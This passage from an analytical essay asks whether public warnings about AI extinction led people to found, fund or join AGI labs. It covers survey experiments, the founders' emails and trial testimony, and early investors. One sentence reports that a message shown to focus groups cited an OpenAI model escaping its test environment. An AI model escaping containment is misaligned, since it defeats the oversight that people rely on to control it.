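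Coxon wrote in the post that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He meant to alarm people, but a pitch to investors could include much the same sentence, so the warning could also serve as the advertisement it was alleged to be.

The post's effect on interest in AI is hard to tell because other AI news broke the same day. South First's *AI could kill us all by the end of the decade* (2026) reports that a few hours before the post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic, then said that information about their progress had reached OpenAI.

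The view count still measures attention to Coxon's post, although news of the mathematical result may have enlarged his audience. Crediting him with any rise that week in searches for AGI, applications to AI companies or share prices would be much riskier, because people had just learned that AI could solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Some of them would have become more interested in AI without reading his post.

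### What hearers come to fear

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

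The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These changes are small, but people read only five headlines. Whichever headlines they had read, they remained more concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

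The awareness effect requires people who hear warnings to conclude that AGI is feasible and powerful, and the researchers measured this only partly. They asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and they acknowledge that this question may conflate how likely something is with how much it would matter. A higher rating could come from someone who now thinks AI is more powerful or from someone who thinks it is less safe. In the second experiment, they also asked how powerful people perceived AI to be, which is much closer to what the awareness effect requires. However, the article focuses on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms and reports no result for the question about power.

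A live event produced larger changes, but the evidence about their cause is weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded.

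Of the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates how far most people moved. They had chosen from seven ranges, which the researchers converted to midpoints, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. The audience's starting estimate was already ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some people may also have felt they were expected to give a higher answer, even in an anonymous poll. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

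Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Ten is a tiny sample, but the people best able to build AGI are experts, and they may learn little new from a warning.

### Whether hearers want AI slowed

In several studies, researchers also asked people what they wanted done. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, summarises an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. It also raised the share who rated the existential risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. The author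 urges caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Two smaller studies had similar results, but neither is strong evidence. In a pilot study by Wilson, 56% of people who read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative built support for safety rules in both camps. That narrative began with jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then warned of catastrophe, so the support can't be attributed to the warning of catastrophe alone.

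Trippenbach and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, because their method only ranks messages against each other. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes. But a message can persuade many people and still rank below one about their children. The fieldwork ran on 20 and 21 October 2025, ending the day before the superintelligence statement came out.

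### Whether hearers want more AI

All of these studies measured fear, support for restraint, or both. None measured whether a warning of catastrophe made anyone want to build AGI, invest in it or work for a company trying to build it. The closest evidence comes from the Oxford experiment, in which people were asked what they intended to do in the next six months. Those who had read the frightening or the hopeful article were slightly more likely to plan to look for more information and start a conversation about the risks of AI rather than the opportunities.

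Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages increased support for government subsidies for AI adoption and reduced support for regulating AI. Researchers could easily run the same experiment with a warning about extinction and a question about funding AGI laboratories. If the critics are right, the warning should raise support for funding too, at least among some readers.

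The most suggestive evidence on racing comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to let their armed forces use it, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see the danger as a reason their country needs the technology. The racing version of the claim assumes that governments think the same way.

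But this is a correlation, and nobody in the survey received a warning. People who believe that AI is very powerful might rate both its risks and its military value highly, whatever they have heard from Bostrom or Hinton. Believing that AI is beneficial also predicted support much better. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an American survey, found that people who saw greater risk were more likely to favour slowing AI down and banning some kinds of it. The two findings are compatible, since a person can want companies to slow down and still want the army to have the best AI.

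Even a well-designed survey of the public might miss the rare reader who goes on to start or fund an AGI company. If Hoes and Gilardi divided their participants equally, about 2,700 read the catastrophic headlines, so a reaction that occurs in one reader in a thousand would have affected only two or three of them. Trippenbach and colleagues, who think extinction is a poor message for the general public, concede in a footnote that people in AI safety "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and that this made them unusual. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI may have been unusual in the same way.

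## Founders' own accounts: DeepMind and OpenAI

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI explained their reasons in posts, private emails and, in 2026, under oath. Some did so before their companies existed. The evidence for this link is more direct than for any other link in the claim.

### Shane Legg and the idea of superintelligence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, four years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Hawking warned about AI on the BBC. If a warning influenced their decision, it was an earlier and less well-known one.

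Legg had thought about the subject for about ten years. He has said that Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him around 2000 that AGI was coming. Kurzweil, an inventor, argued that exponential growth in computing power would make machines as intelligent as people within a few decades, and he looked forward to this. Legg went to work for an AI start-up, later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to its founder, Ben Goertzel, and then took a doctorate in the theory of intelligent machines.

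His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics, but at the end he discusses the dangers of superintelligent machines. He wrote that such a machine would come close to absolute power, if anything ever did, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity instead. In 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, he said on the online forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

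Legg wrote the thesis two years before he had a company to promote, so it is good evidence of what he believed. He already thought superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful and dangerous. He did not explain which of those beliefs made him want to build it, but the order in which he came to them suggests that his excitement came first.

Journalist Keach Hagey's *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. But Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted to hasten "the singularity", the point at which machines overtake people, and only later became known for his fears. If his early writing drew the founder to AGI, Yudkowsky influenced DeepMind by promoting AGI rather than by warning about it.

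Hassabis has described a more conventional ambition. On the day he won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, he said his dream had been to model his laboratory on Bell Labs, the American industrial laboratory that helped develop modern computing, according to The Star's *AI is having its Nobel moment* (2024). He said this fourteen years after founding DeepMind, on a day when he had reason to emphasize science, so this is weak evidence of what motivated him in 2010.

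### Peter Thiel's money

Few investors in 2010 would have listened to DeepMind's three founders, who wanted to build AGI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an exception. He was already funding Yudkowsky's research institute, which later became MIRI, and he also funded its annual AI conference. Hassabis met Thiel through that conference and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people.

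This is the clearest case of the people who worried about AI helping somebody to build it, but they helped by providing an introduction. At the 2010 conference, Hassabis discussed how neuroscience might guide the design of AGI, and Legg discussed how to measure a machine's intelligence. Neither talk was a warning, and an investor could have liked them without being afraid of AI.

Thiel had heard plenty of warnings by then, and they may have impressed him with the power of AI without making him worry about the danger. That would fit his talk in September 2025, when he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate campaigner] or Eliezer", according to recordings reported by Gizmodo. But his later behaviour would fit just as well if his interest in AI had come from a wider concern about technological stagnation.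 Hagey describes him as preoccupied with stagnation and pushing others towards "hard tech" of many kinds, so he might have backed an ambitious AI company even if he had never met anyone who feared AI.

The money mainly let DeepMind start sooner. The company had no product to sell, and it needed to pay researchers for years before they produced anything remarkable. Neural networks did not become fashionable until late 2012, when a program built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Thanks to Thiel and other early investors, DeepMind already had a team by then, and Google bought the company in January 2014. Without Thiel, the founders might have found another investor within months, or they might have had to wait for the excitement of 2012.

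### Altman's fears in February 2015

In early 2015, Sam Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups. His remark about the greatest threat to humanity comes from a blog post he wrote that February, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he argued that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous without hating people. He noted that people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any ill, and that a machine might likewise wipe out humanity without malice, to use the resources for something else.

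In 2015, Sam Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known warning of the previous year, the best thing he had seen on the topic and told his readers it was well worth their time. He co-founded OpenAI later that year. If anyone followed the path from warning to company that critics describe, Altman is the obvious candidate.

Altman's post also gives other reasons for believing in AGI, some of which predate Bostrom's book. As a student, Altman had worked in Stanford's AI laboratory, where his adviser had become excited about AI again because brain research suggested that a single algorithm might underlie all human intelligence. Altman thought the world might be "one algorithm away" from matching it. He was also struck that computers had gone from Pong to convincing virtual reality in forty years. Bostrom's book probably strengthened a belief Altman already held, and may have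 made it seem more urgent.

In the second part of his post, Altman called for governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He did not propose to build anything in the post. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who had all taken part in MIRI's 2013 conversation about strategy. Altman was therefore talking directly to people in the circle that the critics blame, and at that point he concluded, as they would have wanted, that someone should restrain AI.

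### "Someone other than Google"

Three months later, Altman proposed a different plan in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts made public. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

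Altman's argument in the email has two premises, that nobody can stop AI and that Google should not develop it first. Neither premise is that AI is dangerous, and the first is the opposite of what most people who give warnings hope their audience will conclude. Altman also had to believe that AI would be powerful enough for its owner to matter a great deal, and Bostrom's book might have influenced him on this point. But a reader who accepted everything in the book and still thought governments could stop AI would have had no reason to write the email.

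The email is strong evidence in some ways, because Altman wrote it privately, almost seven months before OpenAI existed, and named both a rival and a plan. But he was also asking a favour of Musk, a billionaire whose fear of AI was public knowledge, so he had good reason to present the idea in terms Musk would like.

By 24 June the plan's mission was "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Altman wanted to begin with seven to ten people. Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. The plan also made safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

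Altman had been preparing a public letter in favour of regulating AI, and in the same email he suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was running. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out, and offered to leave Musk's name off. In this case a plan to build AGI delayed a warning, whereas the awareness effect requires the warning to come first.

### Musk and Larry Page

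Musk feared AI before he helped found OpenAI, and at first he acted on that fear in other ways. In October 2014 he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and three months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe. He also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

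Musk attributes the change to a quarrel with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. He described it to the jury in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. In his account, as reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about machines. Musk testified that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists".

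He then asked what the opposite of Google would be, and answered that it would be an open-source nonprofit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he said Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time. He was afraid of what AI might do, especially in the hands of a company whose co-founder did not seem concerned about it.

Founders usually avoid saying whether their lab would have existed without a particular event, but Musk testified outright that OpenAI would not have existed without the insult. Courthouse News reports that he was most animated at this point. His claim is still hard to believe in full, because Altman proposed the laboratory and the surviving emails of May and June do not mention Page. The date of the quarrel is also unclear. Musk dated it to 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg,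 2026), but his biographer Walter Isaacson puts it at a birthday party in 2013. If it happened in 2013, Musk waited two years to act. If it happened after May 2015, it came too late to prompt Altman's email, although it might have persuaded Musk to fund the laboratory.

Musk was also suing for more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for Altman's removal. His case depended on the claim that he had founded a charity to protect humanity. Yet on 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, he had written to Altman that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was probably better to have a standard company with a nonprofit alongside. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about such emails and about the tax deductions he took for his donations. Musk replied that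 the questions were designed to trick him. Just after arguing that AI is safe only out of the hands of people who want to make money from it, he also acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit.

After deliberating for two hours on 18 May 2026, the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The jury did not settle whose account of OpenAI's founding was true.

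Altman himself testified about a different danger. According to Newsday (2026), he told the court that "part of the reason we started OpenAI" was that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. The remark was useful to Altman's defence because Musk had sought control of OpenAI. But it agrees with Altman's email of June 2015, in which he proposed five people to govern the technology and said that a "distributed version of the future" seemed safest.

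Musk's private emails are more convincing than his testimony, because he wrote them to colleagues at the time, when he wasn't trying to win a lawsuit. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, after Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had called his fears hysterical, Musk wrote that AI called for caution and that no one company or person should control it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." A reporter had asked for his reaction, so he may have been drafting a public reply, but he gave the same reason in private.

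Musk and Altman's fear in these emails is often specifically of Google building AI, which critics tend to merge with fear of AI as such. Only the fear of Google's AI gives a reason to start a laboratory, because it could be relieved by somebody else building AI first. The fear of AI as such may have been necessary too, since few people worry that much about which company will win an ordinary market. But Musk and Altman needed a rival as well as a warning, and Google had become that rival by buying DeepMind six months before *Superintelligence* came out.

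### What recruits joined for

OpenAI needed researchers to compete with Google, and fear alone could not have attracted them. On 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". Each man drafted an opening. They wrote about benefiting humanity, freedom from any duty to make money, and AI as an extension of individual human wills, and neither mentioned extinction or any other catastrophe. Further down, the published announcement conceded that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly.

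If talk of danger attracts people to AI, it is odd that the founders left it out here. Brockman had said that the messaging should appeal to researchers, or at least to those OpenAI wanted to hire. The founders evidently thought that a mission and a famous group of colleagues would appeal to these researchers more than a threat would.

Money also mattered. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to his whole team, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI raised its salary offers to founding researchers from $175,000 to $275,000, plus some YC stock. According to Brockman's notes from February 2016, Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, so he gave up a great deal to join OpenAI. John Schulman gave up little or nothing, since he had an offer of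 $250,000 from DeepMind and thought he could easily get $300,000.

Zaremba's sacrifice is evidence that he wanted something besides money, but that could have been safety, openness, good company or the chance to build AGI. Altman reported that recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side", which suggests an ethical motive, though it is unclear which one. Altman was writing to the man funding the laboratory, so he may have chosen the quotation with care.

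OpenAI's openness was partly a way to recruit researchers. In January 2016, Musk forwarded a message from someone who warned him that making powerful AI freely available might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever, who had left Google to help found OpenAI, replied that the company would be right to share less as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

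### Altman and Yudkowsky on their influence

In February 2023, Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

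Altman is a strong witness for critics of the warnings, but his post is weaker evidence than it looks. He wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI's founding and did not say who "many of us" were. He was also needling Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI was likely to kill everyone, by joking that he had helped to start it. Of the post's three claims, the one about DeepMind's funding has independent support, but the one about OpenAI is harder to confirm. In 2015 Altman praised Bostrom in the first part of a blog post and named Google in his private email proposing the laboratory, but he did not mention Yudkowsky in either.

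It also isn't clear that Altman was talking about warnings, since Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm could have interested people in AGI as easily as his later fears.

Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI came out of the effort to warn people, and considers its founding a catastrophe. In a 2023 interview excerpted by Quotewise, he said that OpenAI "came out of" a conference on how to address the risk of an AI disaster, and called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He was almost certainly referring to the Future of Life Institute's meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Musk attended and which produced that month's open letter. Elsewhere he has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

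He objected to OpenAI's remedy of opening everything up, which he believed would only speed up AI development. He thought its founders were worried that a secret elite would control AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. The emails are consistent with his view of the founders' worries, since Musk and Altman wrote much more about who would control AI than about how to make it safe.

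Yudkowsky has some credibility because he was admitting that his own cause had failed badly. But he was not one of the founders, and he had an interest in blaming the billionaires for misunderstanding the message rather than blaming the message itself. The conference took place four months before Altman's email and eleven months before the launch, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's account but does not prove it. Musk, a founder who attended the conference, gave the jury a different account.

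The table puts the main statements to the four questions for testimony.

| Statement | When | How specific | What the speaker stood to gain | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's thesis | 2008, two years before DeepMind | A detailed theory of machine intelligence, but no plan for a company | A doctorate | No answer |
| Altman's blog post | February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch | Bostrom's book by name | Perhaps a reputation for foresight | Superhuman AI is very likely at some point |
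| Altman's email to Musk | May 2015, almost seven months before the launch | A named rival and a plan | Musk's money and support | AI comes anyway, perhaps from Google |
| Musk's emails about DeepMind | February 2016, two months after the launch | A named rival and a rough probability | A harder-working team | DeepMind may win |
| Altman's post about Yudkowsky | February 2023, seven years after the launch | Three claims, no dates and no names except Yudkowsky's | A joke at a critic's expense | AGI would be further off |
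| Musk's testimony | April 2026, ten years after the launch | One quarrel, with a disputed date | Victory in court and damage to a competitor | OpenAI would not exist |
| Altman's testimony | May 2026, ten years after the launch | A general principle | A defence against Musk's claims | No answer |

Founders gave the most credit to warnings, or to the people behind them, in some of their latest and vaguest statements. Their earliest private statements are about Google. This counts against the simplest version of the awareness effect, in which a founder reads a warning and sets out to build what it describes. A more complicated version is still possible, in which Altman and Musk came to believe the stakes were enormous because of warnings, but acted because of Google's lead.

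### Without the warnings

If nobody had publicly warned about AI before 2016, DeepMind would probably still have existed, since Legg and Hassabis had ambitions that did not depend on such warnings. It might have struggled to find its first investor, though, if there had been no conference for Hassabis to attend. It is less clear that OpenAI would have existed.

Google did not need a warning to invest in AI. It started a neural network group, Google Brain, in 2011. After the image-recognition result of 2012, it hired Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, and then bought DeepMind. According to Musk, the head of Google was not worried about the danger. Zuckerberg, who said that talk of danger seemed far-fetched, was paying for a laboratory that offered one researcher more than a million dollars a year. Two of the biggest spenders on AI in 2015 were therefore run by people who had heard the warnings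 and dismissed them.

They were responding to results, and so was much of OpenAI. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wrote that the past five years had shown neural networks to be "right all along", held back only by slow computers. His argument for building AGI did not rely on Bostrom's ideas. A month later, OpenAI's system beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the company's next step, and called the victory "the triggering event". Brockman and Sutskever were by then discussing how to turn OpenAI into a business, because they thought AGI would need far more money than donors could supply.

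Fear of AI brought in comparatively little money. In November 2015, Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. He gave about $38 million. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, in a draft agreement intended to promote Microsoft's cloud service. By July 2017, OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 of the specialised chips used to train neural networks, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 such chips.

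Many of those 55 people would have worked on AI somewhere else. Economists and philosophers use the term replaceability for how likely it is that someone else would have done the same thing at about the same time. Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI, and Zaremba and Schulman had offers from its competitors, so hiring them mostly moved existing talent within the field. Brockman is an exception because he came from the payments company Stripe. Altman and Musk are also exceptions, and were probably the hardest to replace, since few other people in 2015 had the money, contacts and inclination to set up a new laboratory to compete with Google.

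Altman's reasoning in May 2015 implies that replaceability was high, because he thought AI was going to happen anyway. He had an interest in believing this, since he was about to build it himself. The belief is also in tension with his plan to beat Google to AGI. If OpenAI succeeded, AGI would come sooner than it would have without OpenAI, unless the company slowed Google down, for example by hiring away its best researchers.

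## Companies and careers begun out of concern for safety

People who had helped found or run OpenAI started three more companies that aimed to build AGI or superintelligence: Anthropic in 2021, xAI in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up the AGI race than the people who fear it, because they keep founding, funding and joining the companies in it. This description fits Anthropic much better than the other two.

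### Why Dario Amodei left OpenAI

Amodei was still a biophysicist when he debated strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites this debate to show that Amodei's fears can't have begun as a way to sell AI. It is good evidence for that, but it also helps critics who argue that worrying about AI leads people to build it, because it shows that a future founder was worried about AI before he worked on it. It doesn't show that worry drew him into the field, since he may simply have found AI interesting.

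At OpenAI, Amodei first worked mainly on safety. In 2017 he told 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei led a faction that wanted more caution but usually lost.

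Amodei has given slightly different reasons for leaving OpenAI. In a 2023 interview, he said he had wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). On a later podcast, he cited his convictions about safety and scaling laws, according to TelecomLive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on leaving Sam Altman's OpenAI to start Anthropic*. Scaling laws describe the regular way AI models improve with more data and computing power. He had seen this pattern in experiments with GPT-2 in 2019, when many people inside and outside OpenAI "didn't believe it at all".

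The second conviction matters because people could act on their fear without starting a company. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei, also left OpenAI in 2021, but founded a nonprofit research group. Someone who shared Amodei's fears but expected little from larger models would have had no reason to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for computing.

### Anthropic's first backers

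Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021 for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment (Anthropic, 2021). Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

Tallinn is the clearest case of an investor who funded AI because he feared it. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he doubted AI was dangerous until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009. He later invested in DeepMind and then Anthropic, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". The conversation was private, but Torres credits Yudkowsky's public blog posts with persuading Tallinn, and the two might never have met without them.

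Tallinn led the round despite misgivings. He was glad to see a company focused on safety but thought that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the rest. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI. In 2023, after Anthropic did not sign the letter calling for a pause, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed".

On the podcast Manifold, Tallinn said that he tried not to accelerate the AI companies he invested in and was "always like a small investor". That is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first funding round, although Torres puts his own share at $25 million, only about a fifth of the round.

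Moskovitz's motives are less clear. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he says he began investing in AI in 2012, when he still dismissed the danger as "sci-fi". He therefore did not need a warning to invest. He later became a major donor to AI safety work, and by October 2025 he was an observer on Anthropic's board. He told Stratechery that he did not feel "super resolved" about whether funding AI research, including safety research, also creates dangerous capabilities.

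Anthropic's next funding round raised $580 million. Anthropic said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which put in about $500 million for non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist and may well have cared about AI risk. He was also a speculator, who later went to prison for fraud, and he probably wanted to make a profit too.

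The two rounds led by people from the safety movement raised a total of $704 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so these rounds supplied about half a percent of its funding. Later investors included Google, Amazon and Salesforce, which had commercial reasons to want a stake in a rival to OpenAI. But the early money mattered far more than its share suggests if Anthropic could not have started without it.

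### Whether other investors would have paid

Tallinn thinks Anthropic could have started without his money. He has argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if it had not had investors like him. He believes the founders chose such investors because they did not want profit to play a big part in their strategy.

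Anj Midha, another early investor, remembers much less interest from venture capitalists. He says 21 of 22 turned Anthropic down, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). According to a summary of the interview, Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, they refused because they did not know what GPT-3 was.

Both men have reasons to remember it as they do. Tallinn bears less responsibility for speeding up AI if others would have invested anyway, and Midha looks shrewder if nearly everyone else refused. Midha's account fits better with what Matthew Clifford, who had no such stake, wrote about the launch in his newsletter, Thoughts in Between. Clifford said it had almost become conventional wisdom that start-ups could not compete directly with DeepMind and OpenAI on AGI.

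The disagreement also bears on whether Tallinn's strategy could have worked. He could displace investors who didn't care about safety only if such investors were willing to fund Anthropic. If they were, he probably did little to accelerate the company. If almost every venture capitalist had refused, there was little other money to displace, and his investment helped a new competitor start sooner.

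Tallinn and the other investors in Anthropic's first round may not have sped up its funding by much. ChatGPT came out 18 months after that round, and from then on investors knew what a large language model could do. Without the first-round investors, the founders might have raised the money a year or two later, started with less, or stayed at OpenAI.

### xAI and the pause letter

Elon Musk founded X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to a business filing described in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. The open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Musk signed, came out on 22 March. Torres puts the letter first, with Musk signing it and then announcing xAI four months later. The announcement did come after the letter, but the letter cannot have inspired a company that already existed. The release of GPT-4 cannot have inspired it either, because it came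 five days after the filing, although Musk could already see how well ChatGPT was doing.

A pause would have done xAI little harm, since it had no model to stop training, and might have given it time to catch up. That doesn't prove Musk signed for this reason. He had been warning about AI since 2014 and was still doing so when news of the company broke. In a television interview that April, he said AI had the potential for "civilization destruction", as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.

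Torres describes xAI's aim as an AGI that uncovers truths about the universe by rejecting political correctness. Musk has offered an unusual safety argument, that an AI devoted to truth would be safer for people. In 2024 xAI raised $6 billion from investors including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. By then chatbots were a proven business and Musk had built Tesla and SpaceX, which explains the investors' interest better than fear of AI does.

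Large investments do not always produce rapid progress. In March 2026, a month after xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher. The company wants to build AI that is smarter than people and safe. It had no revenue when Fortune (2025) reported that investors were about to value it at more than $30 billion.

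Ilya Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and DST Global. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) attributes the size of the investment to the founders' pedigree. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* also credits the company's unusual approach, so the promise of safety may have helped. But Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder Marc Andreessen had published an essay in 2023 dismissing the fear that AI would kill everyone, so his firm was presumably betting on Sutskever rather than trying to prevent a catastrophe.

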